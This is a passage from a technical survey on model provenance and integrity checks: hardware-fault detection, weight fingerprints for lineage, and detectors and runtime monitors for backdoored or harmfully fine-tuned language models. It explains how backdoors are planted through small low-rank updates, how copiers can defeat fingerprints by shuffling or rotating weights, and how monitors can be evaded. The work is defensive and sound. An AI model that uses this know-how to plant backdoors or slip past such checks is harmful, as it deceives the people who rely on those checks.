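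A gradient norm check therefore detects infinities and flips from 0 to 1 in the high exponent bits during the backward pass. It misses all reversed signs, and usually misses single values that drop to zero and errors of a few percent like those on Ma's machines. It also misses most forward-pass faults, including the query and key faults that do lasting damage. Adding an alarm on attention logits catches the query and key faults that make a score enormous, but not the subtler ones.

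Catching the rest requires doing some calculations twice. Many training programs already do this, because they discard activations to save memory and recompute them for the backward pass. On a healthy GPU, the two results should match exactly. Lei and colleagues compare fingerprints of the two results, use checksums elsewhere, and rerun suspicious multiplications when a GPU would otherwise be idle. Their method slowed training by 0.86%, and after they deployed it, other tests found only one further fault.

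Repeating a calculation on the same chip reveals an error only if the chip doesn't produce the same error again. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the work that had exposed each defective GPU, some GPUs failed every time and others failed about once in 100 million attempts. The researchers therefore split a suspect cluster in half, give both halves the same data, and look for where their results first differ.

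## Can weight statistics show that one model descends from another?

Weight statistics can show that two models share an ancestor, and for many pairs the evidence is overwhelming. These statistics are useful because public records of parentage are poor. On Hugging Face, a repository with nearly three million models, the field that names a model's parent is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a survey in which more than 60% of the models had no documented parent.

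A fingerprint is a statistic that identifies a model or its descendants. The spectral exponents described earlier are one example, but an unrelated model scored higher on them than a pruned descendant did. Researchers have tried simpler and more complex alternatives.

### The spread of the weights, layer by layer

The simplest fingerprint uses only standard deviations. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) compute the standard deviation of the entries of each query, key, value and output matrix in every attention layer. The query matrices of a model with L layers give a list σ₁, σ₂, …, σ_L, which they normalize by subtracting the list's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They do the same for the other three types of matrix. To compare two models, they correlate their lists for each matrix type and average the four correlations. If one model has fewer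 layers, they stretch its lists by interpolation.

Suppose the query matrices of two four-layer models have these standard deviations:

Model A: 0.020, 0.022, 0.026, 0.028
Model B: 0.010, 0.013, 0.014, 0.019

The correlation is 0.927, although the values in A are up to twice as large as those in B. Correlation does not depend on overall scale, so the normalization is needed only to make the plotted curves comparable.

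Fine-tuning barely affects the profile because it changes each weight only slightly. If the changes are a tenth as large as the weights and unrelated to them, the standard deviation rises by about 0.5% (a factor of √1.01). Yoon and colleagues found virtually identical curves for Llama-3.1-70B and a version NVIDIA fine-tuned to follow instructions. The curves also stayed similar when Alibaba turned its Qwen-1.8B into a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLP layers. This conversion, called upcycling, involves copying an ordinary model's MLP layers to create the experts and then continuing training.

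Ye, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight*, seem at first to contradict this stability. They fine-tuned a Llama model and a SmolLM2 model with LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is then added to W. After training on the same dataset, the two models had nearly the same pattern of standard deviations, whatever their original patterns. But Ye and colleagues measured the update BA alone, not the finished matrix W + BA. If the update is a hundredth the size of W and unrelated to it, adding it raises the standard deviation by only 0.005%. The finished model would therefore keep its old profile, however BA's own pattern looked. (Their pattern also has one value for each type of matrix, not one for each layer.)

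For a second statistic, Ye and colleagues took the 16 largest singular values of every matrix, sorted these lists into two clusters, and recorded how often each type of matrix fell into each cluster. In the Llama model, all the query and key matrices fell into one cluster and all the value matrices into the other. The LoRA updates gave exactly the same result as the original model on both datasets. However, Llama models of three different sizes also gave nearly the same result, so this statistic identifies a model family and not a particular checkpoint.

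### The dispute over Pangu

The standard-deviation profile became widely known through an accusation of copying. On 30 June 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. On 4 July, Yoon and colleagues, who call themselves the Honest AGI Community, posted their paper on GitHub, arguing that Huawei had upcycled Pangu from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B rather than training it from scratch.

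Their main evidence was the correlation between the two models' profiles:

| Matrix | Correlation, Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|
| Query | 0.867 |
| Key | 0.928 |
| Value | 0.939 |
| Output | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The profiles of Pangu's MLP matrices also closely resembled those of Qwen2.5-14B, while those of a Qwen mixture-of-experts model did not. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B have different vocabularies. To explain this, Yoon and colleagues guessed that Huawei had reinitialized the vectors of the mismatched tokens.

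The group later added more comparisons, which survive in a copy of its project page posted by the GitHub user sweetsky123 as *LLM-Fingerprint*. Qwen models up to version 2.5 add learned constants, called biases, to their queries, keys and values. Most open models no longer have these biases, but Pangu does, and their profile across layers closely resembled Qwen2.5-14B's. The weights of the normalization layers also matched. The group said that people claiming to work on Pangu had confirmed the accusation, but that it could not verify who they were.

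Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. According to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), the lab said that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab described Pangu as the first large-scale model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. The original analysis disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* notes that the Wayback Machine kept a copy.

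Critics also pointed to a copyright notice in Huawei's published code that named "The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as zhangxinyue (2025) reported on the news site TMTPost. Huawei said it had used some open-source code and labelled it as the licences require. The notice is consistent with that explanation, because a developer can reuse the code that defines a model without reusing its trained weights.

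Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could redo the calculations during the dispute. Researchers have since tested the statistic on other models.

### What a correlation of 0.927 proves

The correlation is a good reason to investigate Pangu further, but it does not establish copying. Yoon and colleagues never measured how often two independently trained models show a correlation this high. In the four-layer example above, the correlation reached 0.927 just because both lists rise. Real models have dozens of layers, which makes an accidental match less likely. But neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so 48 layers carry much less information than 48 independent measurements. An ordinary significance test assumes independent measurements, so it would exaggerate the evidence.

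The comparison group was also small, with ten models besides Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B. By the rule described earlier, even ten independent draws could only limit the chance of a false positive to one in eleven, and these were not independent, because most came from Alibaba. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, and the highest were close to Pangu's score.

The individual correlations are also weaker evidence than they look. The group conceded that some other models overlap in their value and output matrices, the two types with the highest correlations in the Pangu comparison. The matching biases and normalization weights add some support, but they aren't independent evidence if a common architecture and training recipe can shape all these profiles. Yoon and colleagues also cite Pangu as proof that the fingerprint survives further training on 13 trillion tokens, the amount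 Huawei says it used, but this argument is circular because it assumes that Pangu began as Qwen.

*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) tested the profile on a much larger set of more than 110 pairs of models. Some pairs came from independent developers, some were different sizes from the same series, and some shared a base model. Pairs with a shared base scored high, which supports the method. The scores of independent pairs overlapped with those of same-series pairs, so the profile could not reliably tell whether two models came from the same developer.

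Chen and colleagues' own statistic did better, separating the shared-base pairs perfectly from the same-series pairs. It uses the Frobenius norm of each matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a matrix whose entries average about zero, this is the standard deviation times the square root of the number of entries. For any one type of matrix, the number of entries is the same in every layer, so the two methods should give nearly the same correlation. The improvement probably comes from including the three MLP matrices. If so, the similarity between Pangu's and Qwen's MLP profiles is stronger evidence than the attention profiles alone, though it still has no measured false-positive rate.

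A low correlation proves even less, because anyone who knows about the test can change the profile. Attention scores depend on the product of queries and keys, so doubling every entry of a layer's query matrix and halving every entry of its key matrix doesn't change the model's output (any biases have to be scaled too). By choosing a different factor for each layer, a copier could give both profiles almost any shape. Normalization doesn't undo this, because it removes only a factor that is the same in every layer.

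### An exact test from shuffled units

A better test would compare individual weights and have a known false-positive rate. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to calculate that rate without collecting any other models. Its null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights, so two models can count as independent even if they learned from the same data or one learned to imitate the other's outputs.

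The test relies on the hidden units of an MLP layer having no natural order. Before training, the weights of every unit come from the same random distribution, so any order is as likely as any other. Ordinary training treats the units alike, so shuffling them before training gives the same result as shuffling them afterward. A shuffled copy of the finished model is therefore as likely to result from training as the model itself. Statisticians call such copies exchangeable.

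To test model A against a suspect B, the tester proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the similarity between A and B, for example from the distance between their weights.
2. Shuffle the hidden units of A at random, moving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights together, and compute the similarity again.
3. Repeat this T times.
4. Find where the original similarity ranks among all T + 1 values.

If B is independent of A, A's actual order is no more likely to match B than a shuffled order is, so the unshuffled copy is equally likely to take any rank. With T shuffles, its chance of ranking first is 1/(T + 1), so 99 shuffles can give a p-value as low as 0.01. If B is a fine-tuned copy of A, each unit in B still resembles the unit in the same position in A, so shuffling destroys most of the similarity.

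Reaching a p-value of one in a million this way would take about a million shuffles. Zhu and colleagues therefore devised a faster version. It computes the cosine similarity between every unit in a layer of A and every unit in the same layer of B, and finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. It then measures how close this matching is to the original order with Spearman's rank correlation:

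r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

where h is the number of units and dᵢ is the difference between the position of unit i and that of its match. With four units, of which the last two are swapped, the squared differences add up to 2 and r is 0.8. For independent models, the matching is a random permutation, and statisticians know how r varies in that case. A layer of Llama-2-7B has 11,008 hidden units, so r would typically be within 0.01 of zero. Even a value of 0.05 would be more than five standard deviations away.

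The last step combines the p-values by summing −2 ln p over all the layers. Suppose each of 32 layers gives an unremarkable p-value of 0.05. The sum is then 191.7, whereas for independent models it would average 64 with a standard deviation of 11.3, so the combined evidence against independence is very strong.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs. The listed p-values for Llama 2 and its descendants were below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic can represent. One of these descendants, Llemma, had trained on 750 billion further tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. For four independent models compared with Llama 2, the test on the weights gave unremarkable p-values between 0.16 and 0.60. The researchers also trained two models on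 the same data with the same program, changing only the starting weights and the data order. The test did not identify them as related at any of the four stages checked.

Comparing the models' outputs worked much worse. CodeLlama, which Meta fine-tuned from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its predictions than the independently trained original LLaMA did.

The exact p-value requires assumptions about only one of the two models, so the developer of A, who knows how A was trained, can trust a low p-value without relying on anything the maker of B says. But a low p-value doesn't show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third. Two teams that used the same program and the same random seed might also get a low p-value without any copying, because their models would start from the same weights. *SeedPrints* reports that traces of the starting seed remain detectable throughout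 training.

### When the copier rearranges the model

A copier can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. The shuffle doesn't change the model's outputs, but the best matching between A's and B's units no longer follows the original order. The test's false-positive rate stays the same, but it can no longer detect the copy.

Zhu and colleagues' second test uses the two input matrices of a SwiGLU layer, the gate and up matrices. The layer multiplies their results unit by unit, so a copier who reorders the rows of one matrix must reorder the rows of the other in the same way. The test runs text through both models, matches their units once by gate activations and once by up activations, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Both matchings recover the same shuffle if one model is a shuffled copy of the other, but they have no reason to agree if the models are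 independent.

This version is not proven to give exact p-values, but on the 141 independent pairs its values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. For every related pair, the value was at most 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸.

A stronger copier might replace whole layers. Zhu and colleagues took Vicuna, a fine-tuned Llama 2, and replaced each of its 32 MLP layers in turn with one twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate the original. The test still detected the relationship in every replaced layer, presumably because the new units had to learn much of what the old ones computed. For models without SwiGLU layers, they trained a SwiGLU layer to imitate each ordinary MLP layer and compared the imitations. The test gave a value of 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and one of its fine-tuned versions, compared with 0.36 for GPT-2 and its separately trained predecessor.

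The test can also compare any layer of one model with any layer of another. Meta had said it made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B. The test identified which of the larger model's 32 blocks probably supplied each of the smaller model's 28. In the first MLP layer, the 8,192 units that Meta kept came from all parts of the original 14,336.

Yoon and colleagues compared only summary statistics. They could have tested the claim about Pangu much more directly by checking whether the units in its experts match those in Qwen's MLP layers.

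### Removing what all trained networks share

A third approach builds a fingerprint that shuffling cannot change, so no matching of units is needed. Thakur and Khoury multiply the output matrix of each MLP layer by its input matrix:

M = W_out · W_in

If someone copies a model and reorders its hidden units, the rows of W_in and the columns of W_out are reordered in the same way, so the product M = W_out W_in stays the same. The rescaling of hidden units described earlier also cancels in M.

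As described earlier, M has an unusually large trace in all the trained language models they examined. Thakur and Khoury therefore split it in two:

M = (tr(M)/d) · I + R

where d is the width of the residual stream and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first part contains the whole trace, which independently trained models have in common. The remainder R has a trace of zero and is particular to the checkpoint.

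Take two unrelated models with

M₁ = [[−3, 1], [2, −1]] and M₂ = [[−1, 2], [0, −3]]

Treated as lists of four numbers, they have a cosine similarity of 0.55 and look related. But both have a trace of −4, so the shared part of each is [[−2, 0], [0, −2]]. Subtracting it leaves

R₁ = [[−1, 1], [2, 1]] and R₂ = [[1, 2], [0, −1]]

whose similarity is exactly zero.

The lineage score is the cosine similarity between the remainders, averaged over the blocks. On small networks trained for the purpose, the size of the shared part alone gave an AUROC of 0.417 for detecting a common ancestor, while the remainder gave 1.0. The remainder also gave 1.0 on 45 pairs of small GPT-2-style models with about 30 million weights each:

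| Relation to the original | Average score |
|---|---|
| Quantized to 8 or 6 bits | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned with LoRA | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned fully | 0.980 |
| Pruned by 30% to 70% | 0.937 |
| Trained to imitate its outputs | 0.002 |
| Trained independently | 0.003 |

On these models, removing the shared part improved the margin by lowering the average similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015. It did not improve the ranking, because the whole product M and the remainder both gave an AUROC of 1.0. The shared part holds only about 2% of M's total squared size in these models, so it distorts the comparison far less than in the two-by-two example.

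Even a plain cosine similarity between the raw weights separated these pairs perfectly. The product is more useful when someone tries to hide that a model was copied. Shuffling the hidden units of four public fine-tuned models, including Llama-2 7B Chat, reduced the plain cosine similarity by more than 93% in each case, while the lineage score changed by less than one ten-millionth.

A copier can still suppress the score by training against it. In a small network, lowering the score to the level of an independent model raised the loss by 1.5%, and pushing it clearly below that level raised the loss by 12%. A copier might accept a 1.5% increase, although nobody has shown that the increase would be the same for a large language model.

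Rotating the residual stream is a more serious threat, because it turns M into QMQᵀ, where Q is a rotation matrix, and so changes the remainder. Thakur and Khoury argue that such a rotation would alter the outputs of ordinary language models, because their normalization layers multiply each coordinate by its own learned scale. But in a model that uses RMSNorm, a copier can first fold these scales into the matrices that follow and set them all to one. A rotation applied consistently throughout the model then leaves every output unchanged. Zhu and colleagues' matching test would still work, because the activations of the hidden units stay the same.

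The calibration is also weaker than that of the shuffling test. Thakur and Khoury have only seven unrelated models for LLaMA-2, so the p-value can't be lower than one in eight. Two of the seven are versions of OpenLLaMA and two are versions of Baichuan, so there may be fewer than seven independent examples. The shuffling test doesn't have this limit because it generates its null distribution from the model under test.

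### Fingerprints from attention matrices

Each attention head has two similar products, QᵀK and the product of its output and value matrices. Any change within a head that preserves its output for every input also preserves these products. HuRef, a method from 2024, compares them between models using cosine similarity. Zhu and colleagues constructed other function-preserving transformations that prevent HuRef from detecting that a model is related to another.

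Rotating the residual stream is one way to change the products. A simple case is reordering its coordinates, which can turn the product [[3, 0], [0, 1]] into [[1, 0], [0, 3]]. The cosine similarity between these two matrices is only 0.6, but both have singular values of 3 and 1. Rotations never change singular values, which measure only stretching. GhostSpec, by Wang, Ma and colleagues, therefore uses the singular values of attention products as its fingerprint. According to Chen and colleagues, another method, SELF, combines singular values with eigenvalues, which this kind of rotation also preserves.

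The tester has to multiply the matrices before computing singular values. Thakur and Khoury tested the singular values of individual matrices and got an AUROC of only 0.73 on their GPT-2 models. On their smaller networks, rescaling the hidden units reduced the AUROC to zero, meaning that every unrelated pair looked more similar than every related one. The tester also has to fold the normalization scales into the products for both models. Otherwise, a copier could change the singular values by folding the scales into only one model.

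Singular values discard all information about direction, and two unrelated models may have similar singular values. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) keeps more of this information by aligning the two models' weight matrices before comparing them. It correctly classified all 60 related pairs and all 90 unrelated pairs. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the same method did worse than chance at telling models of the same series from independent ones. Different sizes in a series usually don't inherit each other's weights, so a lineage test doesn't need to make that distinction.

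### Models with several parents

A merged model has more than one parent, and its maker may not name them. Most merging methods take a weighted average of the parents' weights, or something close to it, so a tester can try to recover each parent's share. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, samples weights at the same positions in every model, which requires downloading only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model with 7 billion parameters. It then looks for the proportions of the candidate parents that best reproduce the merged model's sample.

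Solving for the proportions directly fails because the parents are usually fine-tuned versions of one base model, so their weights are almost identical. The tool requires the proportions to add up to one, so it can subtract the base and work only with the differences. Suppose two weights are (10, 10) in the base, (11, 10) and (10, 12) in the parents, and (10.5, 10.5) in the merged model. The differences from the base are (1, 0) and (0, 2) for the parents and (0.5, 0.5) for the merged model. Half of the first parent's difference plus a quarter of the second's gives (0.5, 0.5), so the merged model is 50% first parent, 25% second parent and 25% base.

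For one merged model with a published recipe, the estimated proportions were within 0.011 of the true values. For another, whose proportions varied by layer, the estimates had a correlation of 0.999 with the recipe.

Merges are harder to recognize after further training. The tool measures how much a second parent improves the fit. An exact merge scores near 1, and a merge that was later fine-tuned scores about 0.4. An ordinary fine-tuned model with one parent can reach 0.25, because adding an irrelevant second parent always improves the fit a little by chance. Bin Adil and Aamir set the threshold at 0.30 and accept that they will miss some real merges, because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed detection.

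### Why a good fingerprint makes a poor tamper alarm

A fingerprint must survive the changes developers make to a descendant model, including fine-tuning, quantization and pruning. This makes it a poor detector of tampering, which often involves the same operations. Llama-2-7B-chat, Meta's own fine-tuned version, scores 0.995 against its base model on Thakur and Khoury's test. A model that an attacker had backdoored with a similar amount of fine-tuning would probably get a similar score. The test would then correctly identify the backdoored model as a descendant of Llama 2, and a user might wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

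The small shortfall from a perfect score doesn't help much either, because it reflects the size of a change and not its purpose. In the GPT-2 experiments, harmless pruning lowered the score far more than LoRA fine-tuning, which can plant a backdoor with little compute. The standard-deviation profile is even less sensitive, and would barely change whether the new data trained a model to be polite or to respond to a hidden trigger.

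Chen and colleagues compare the overall size of each matrix to distinguish families of models, and the directions of its singular vectors to distinguish descendants of the same base. These directions shift with the amount of data and the method used in post-training, so they could be a better starting point for a tamper alarm than matrix size.

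## Can a fine-tuned model be checked against the trusted version it came from?

Comparing a fine-tuned model with the trusted version it came from can reveal harmful training if the checker knows what harmless training would have done to the same model. Subtracting the trusted weights W₀ from the new weights W gives the update, ΔW = W − W₀, and running both models on the same prompts shows how their activations differ. Harmless fine-tuning also changes weights and activations, so the useful invariant is a normal range of updates, meaning how far and in which directions harmless fine-tuning moves a model.

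Finding that range is the hard part. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) notes that the changes from benign fine-tuning are hard to distinguish from those caused by poisoning, the planting of harmful examples in the training data. That paper compares the two models' outputs rather than their internals.

### Repeating the update with clean data

The most direct way to find the normal range is to fine-tune many times without tampering and measure the results. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) does this for image classifiers with a method called MIST. In its scenario, a company trains a model on trusted data and later updates the model with data the company can't fully inspect. An attacker may have added images to the new data that carry a trigger, such as a small patch, and a false label.

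MIST splits the trusted data in half, trains a model from scratch on one half and fine-tunes it on the other. It does this with 15 different splits to get 15 examples of a clean update. For each class, it runs the test images that the model assigns to that class and records the values in a late layer, just before the nonlinear function. It then scales these values to between −1 and 1 and bins them into a histogram. Pasini and colleagues call this histogram a spectrum, though it is unrelated to singular values. They use histograms because the values of individual units differ greatly between training runs, while the overall distribution is steadier.

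The statistic is the distance between the histograms before and after the update. If the shares in three bins go from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the distance is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. A ten-class model has ten distances, one per class, and MIST uses the clean updates to estimate their averages and how they vary together. It then computes the squared Mahalanobis distance of a new update from those averages. It sets the alarm at the level that one clean update in 1,000 should exceed if the distances follow bell curves. For ten classes, that level is 29.6.

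Pasini and colleagues tested MIST on four image datasets (everyday objects, house numbers, traffic signs and faces) with eight kinds of backdoor attack. After a single update, its average accuracy was 0.95. It detected 89% of the backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 40 clean ones. Accuracy was lowest on faces, at 0.86. Three detectors that search a model for a trigger averaged 0.64 to 0.75, but they had no trusted original to compare with.

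The researchers then inserted one more clean update before the one under test, without remeasuring the normal range. Accuracy fell to 0.89, but this understates the problem, because MIST now flagged 6 of the 40 clean models (15%) when the threshold should have limited this to 0.1%. If one update in 100 were poisoned, about 94% of MIST's alarms would be false. Pasini and colleagues suggest remeasuring the range whenever new trusted data becomes available, and leave longer sequences of updates as an open question.

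Each new measurement takes another 15 training runs. This is practical for ResNet-18, the small classifier in these tests, but not for a large language model, whose users also rarely have the original training data. Even 15 runs are a small sample for estimating the covariance matrix, which has 946 distinct entries for the 43-class traffic-sign dataset. MIST uses a standard correction that pulls the estimated correlations towards zero, but this can't guarantee the intended false-positive rate.

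### Why a small change can do great harm

It would be much cheaper to skip the clean runs and flag any update that is unusually large. But the size of an update is a poor guide to its effect. Take a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W whose weights have a typical size of 0.01, so that its norm is about 41. An attacker adds the update ΔW = uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors of length 1. This update has a norm of 1, only 2.4% of the matrix's norm. For an input a, it adds

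ΔW·a = (v·a)u

to the layer's output. Suppose RMSNorm has given the input a length of √4,096 = 64. The layer's ordinary output then has a length of about 41. If the input is unrelated to v, v·a is typically about 1 and the output barely changes. If the input points along v, the update adds a vector of length 64, which is larger than the whole ordinary output. An attacker who can make a trigger produce such an input has a backdoor. Random noise with the same norm would change the output by only about 1, whatever the input.

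Harmful updates are sometimes larger than harmless ones. *SilentCall* (2026) compared backdoored language models with models fine-tuned using the same recipe and data, minus the poisoned half. At both sizes tested, the backdoored model had moved further from the original. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that simple norms of the LoRA updates perfectly separated backdoored models from clean ones in one collection.

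But the norm also depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the amount of data. Someone who downloads a stranger's model doesn't know these details, so they can't train a matching clean copy. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, tested the norm on language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.74 for identifying harmful fine-tuning.

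### The shape of an update

The backdoor in the example changes the matrix in a single direction, whereas honest fine-tuning may spread its changes over many. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) look for this difference in LoRA adapters, which are LoRA updates shared as separate files. Suppose one update has singular values of 3, 1, 1 and 1, and another has four singular values of 1.73. Both have a norm of 3.46, but the largest singular value makes up 50% of the sum of the singular values in the first update and 25% in the second.

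For each of the four attention matrices in one layer, the method computes this share, the entropy of the singular values, the largest singular value, the norm, and a measure of how heavy-tailed the individual entries are. A simple classifier, trained on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, weighs the resulting 20 numbers. For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, it correctly classified all 100 test adapters, half of them backdoored. Used alone, the norm had an average AUROC of 0.57 to 0.61, compared with 0.75 to 0.98 for the three statistics that describe the update's shape.

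The test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the training adapters, and the attacker did not try to evade the classifier. Such classifiers may fail badly on unfamiliar updates. Bao and colleagues tested PEFTGuard, an earlier classifier for backdoored adapters, on models trained to comply with harmful requests. Its AUROC was between 0.15 and 0.43, worse than guessing.

### Monitoring the new directions while the model runs

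Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, avoid learning from examples of attacks. They use the update only to find out where to look, and then monitor the model's activations in those places as it runs. Singular value decomposition splits any update into pieces like the one in the example:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece pushes the layer's output along its u when the input resembles its v, with a strength set by its singular value σ. The largest pieces tend to correspond to the behaviour that fine-tuning added. If every training step used the same input v, each step would add some vector times vᵀ, and the whole update would be a single piece.

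In every layer except the last three, the monitor takes the 20 largest pieces from each of the two matrices that write to the residual stream, which gives it 40 directions per layer. While the model handles normal traffic, the monitor records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the residual stream and each direction. It flags any later input in which a token's similarity falls outside one of these ranges.

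This rule doesn't assume that values follow a bell curve. If n inputs come from the same source, the latest has a 2/n chance of setting a new minimum or maximum in any one direction. With t directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 29 × 40 = 1,160 monitored directions, so after 45,000 inputs the limit is about 5%. Zhong and Raghunathan keep separate ranges for the user's text and the model's, which doubles the limit. The measured false-positive rates for backdoored models were below 1%, probably because many directions give false alarms on the same inputs and because the monitor ignores values that fall outside the range by less than 0.01.

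Tests of the monitor covered backdoored models that drop their safety rules when a trigger appears, and models that had undergone unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to remove knowledge or abilities. In the unlearning tests, the monitor had to flag questions about the removed material.

| Fine-tuning | Conversations flagged | False-positive rate on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor by LoRA, four attacks | 100% | 0.20% to 0.42% |
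| Backdoor by LoRA, multi-trigger attack | 67% | 0.24% |
| Backdoor by full fine-tuning, three attacks | 93% to 100% | 0.56% to 0.60% |
| Backdoor by poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Unlearning of Harry Potter | 91% | 1.79% |
| Unlearning of hazardous biology and hacking | 36% | 0.74% |
| Unlearning of harmful content in general | 95% | 0.90% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarize the backdoor results as 93% to 100%, but that range excludes the multi-trigger LoRA model. They suspected that its trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in ordinary chats. When they repeated the attack with made-up words, the share of flagged conversations rose only to 70%. The quality of the attacker's training data also seems to matter. In an earlier set of fully fine-tuned models, which were trained on poorer data and wrote incoherently, the monitor flagged between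 56% and 99% of triggered conversations, depending on the attack.

Direction again proved more informative than size. On the five models trained with poisoned reinforcement learning, Zhong and Raghunathan also tried an alarm based on the distance between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. At a false-positive rate of 2%, it caught between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts, depending on the model. The direction monitor caught at least 98.7% on every model.

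The monitor can't clear a model before use, because it reacts only when somebody uses the trigger. If the trigger appears in the traffic used to set the normal ranges, the monitor will treat it as normal. Unless the operator leaves flagged inputs out, each one also widens the range, so the same trigger could pass the next time. An attacker who knows about the method could shuffle the model's hidden dimensions so that subtracting the original no longer isolates the fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that the shuffling would make the difference between the models conspicuously large. A checker could then try to restore the order by matching units, as in the lineage tests.

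The same directions can help an auditor explore what an honest developer trained a model to do. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public assistants and examined the conversations that scored highest and lowest along each direction. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions related to emoji, compared with one or two in the other models. Qwen then used emoji in half of its answers to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 26% and 6% for the others.

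### Filtering the difference in activations

Fine-tuning can also make a model harmful without any trigger. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) tries to detect this before deployment by running the original and fine-tuned models on the same 10 to 30 prompts. For each prompt, it subtracts one model's residual stream from the other's in a middle layer, at the prompt's last token.

Much of this difference may reflect harmless changes in writing style, so CANARY filters it with a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model. CANARY encodes the difference as a few active features, sets those associated with formatting and style to zero, and decodes the rest back into a vector. The score is the squared length of the result:

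S = ‖Dec(mask(Enc(h_new − h_old)))‖²

A checker compares the average score with the scores of models known to have had clean fine-tuning.

Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on a mix of harmless and harmful medical advice. CANARY's AUROC was 1.000 at every level tested, from 1% to 20% harmful data. A method that looked for harmful answers found nothing when less than 7.5% of the data was harmful. When Parekh added harmless legal text or random tokens instead, CANARY's AUROC was about 0.5, so it doesn't respond to every kind of added data.

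The results are weaker on other models and with LoRA fine-tuning. The paper's abstract reports a perfect score at 1% for four architectures, but the paper's results for the other three are at 5% and 10%. At 5%, the AUROC for SmolLM2-1.7B was about 0.82. Fine-tuning the half-billion-parameter model with only a small LoRA update lowered its AUROC to between 0.82 and 0.86. In Bao and colleagues' tests on larger models, most of which also used LoRA, CANARY's AUROC was only 0.66 to 0.73.

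Even the perfect score is puzzling. If CANARY measured harmful training, the gap between clean and contaminated models should grow with the amount of harmful data, but it barely changed. The gap was 3.28 standard deviations at 1% contamination, 2.99 at 10% and 3.67 at 20%.

Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable contamination assumes that the score does rise in proportion:

r* = Φ⁻¹(AUROC) · σ√2 / c

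Here Φ⁻¹ converts the desired AUROC into standard deviations (1.645 for an AUROC of 0.95), σ is the spread of the scores, and c is how much the score rises per unit of contamination. For the half-billion-parameter model, Parekh gives σ = 0.59 and c ≈ 25, and states a limit of about 0.3%. But at an AUROC of 0.95, these values give 1.645 × 0.59 × 1.414 / 25 = 0.055, or 5.5%. At 1% contamination, they predict an AUROC of about 0.62, but the measured AUROC was 1.000. No single value of c fits the measurements, because the measured gaps imply a c of about 194 at 1% contamination and 11 at 20%.

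A few harmful examples may be enough to push the score to a ceiling, or the contaminated models may differ from the clean ones in some way that has little to do with how much harmful data they were trained on. The tests with legal text and random tokens count against the second explanation, but they don't rule it out. Testing much lower levels of contamination would help, because the score should eventually fall back to normal.

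### Comparing an update with known examples

Bao and colleagues' own method, TRACE, produces a score that does rise with the share of harmful data. It uses only weights. They fine-tune copies of the trusted model on pure examples of three kinds of behaviour: complying with harmful requests, refusing them, and doing ordinary tasks. Averaging the updates from the first kind gives a harmful reference, C. The other two kinds together give a harmless reference, N. TRACE then finds the combination of references that comes closest to the unknown update,

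ΔW ≈ γ_C·C + γ_N·N, with neither coefficient below zero

and the score is γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N). If the coefficients are 0.2 and 0.6, the score is 0.25. Doubling the update doubles both coefficients and leaves the score at 0.25, so the score depends on the update's direction and not its size.

Across 760 models fine-tuned on data with harmful shares from 0% to 100%, the rank correlation between TRACE's score and the harmful share was at least 0.986 for each of four base models. A stricter test used pairs of models trained on identical prompts, with different answers only to the harmful ones, so that one model learned to comply and the other to refuse. TRACE distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.99, so it responds to what the model learned to do, not just to the presence of harmful topics. The AUROC was above 0.999 on new data that shared no prompts with the references, but 0.91 in one setting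 that seemed easier because its data resembled the references' data.

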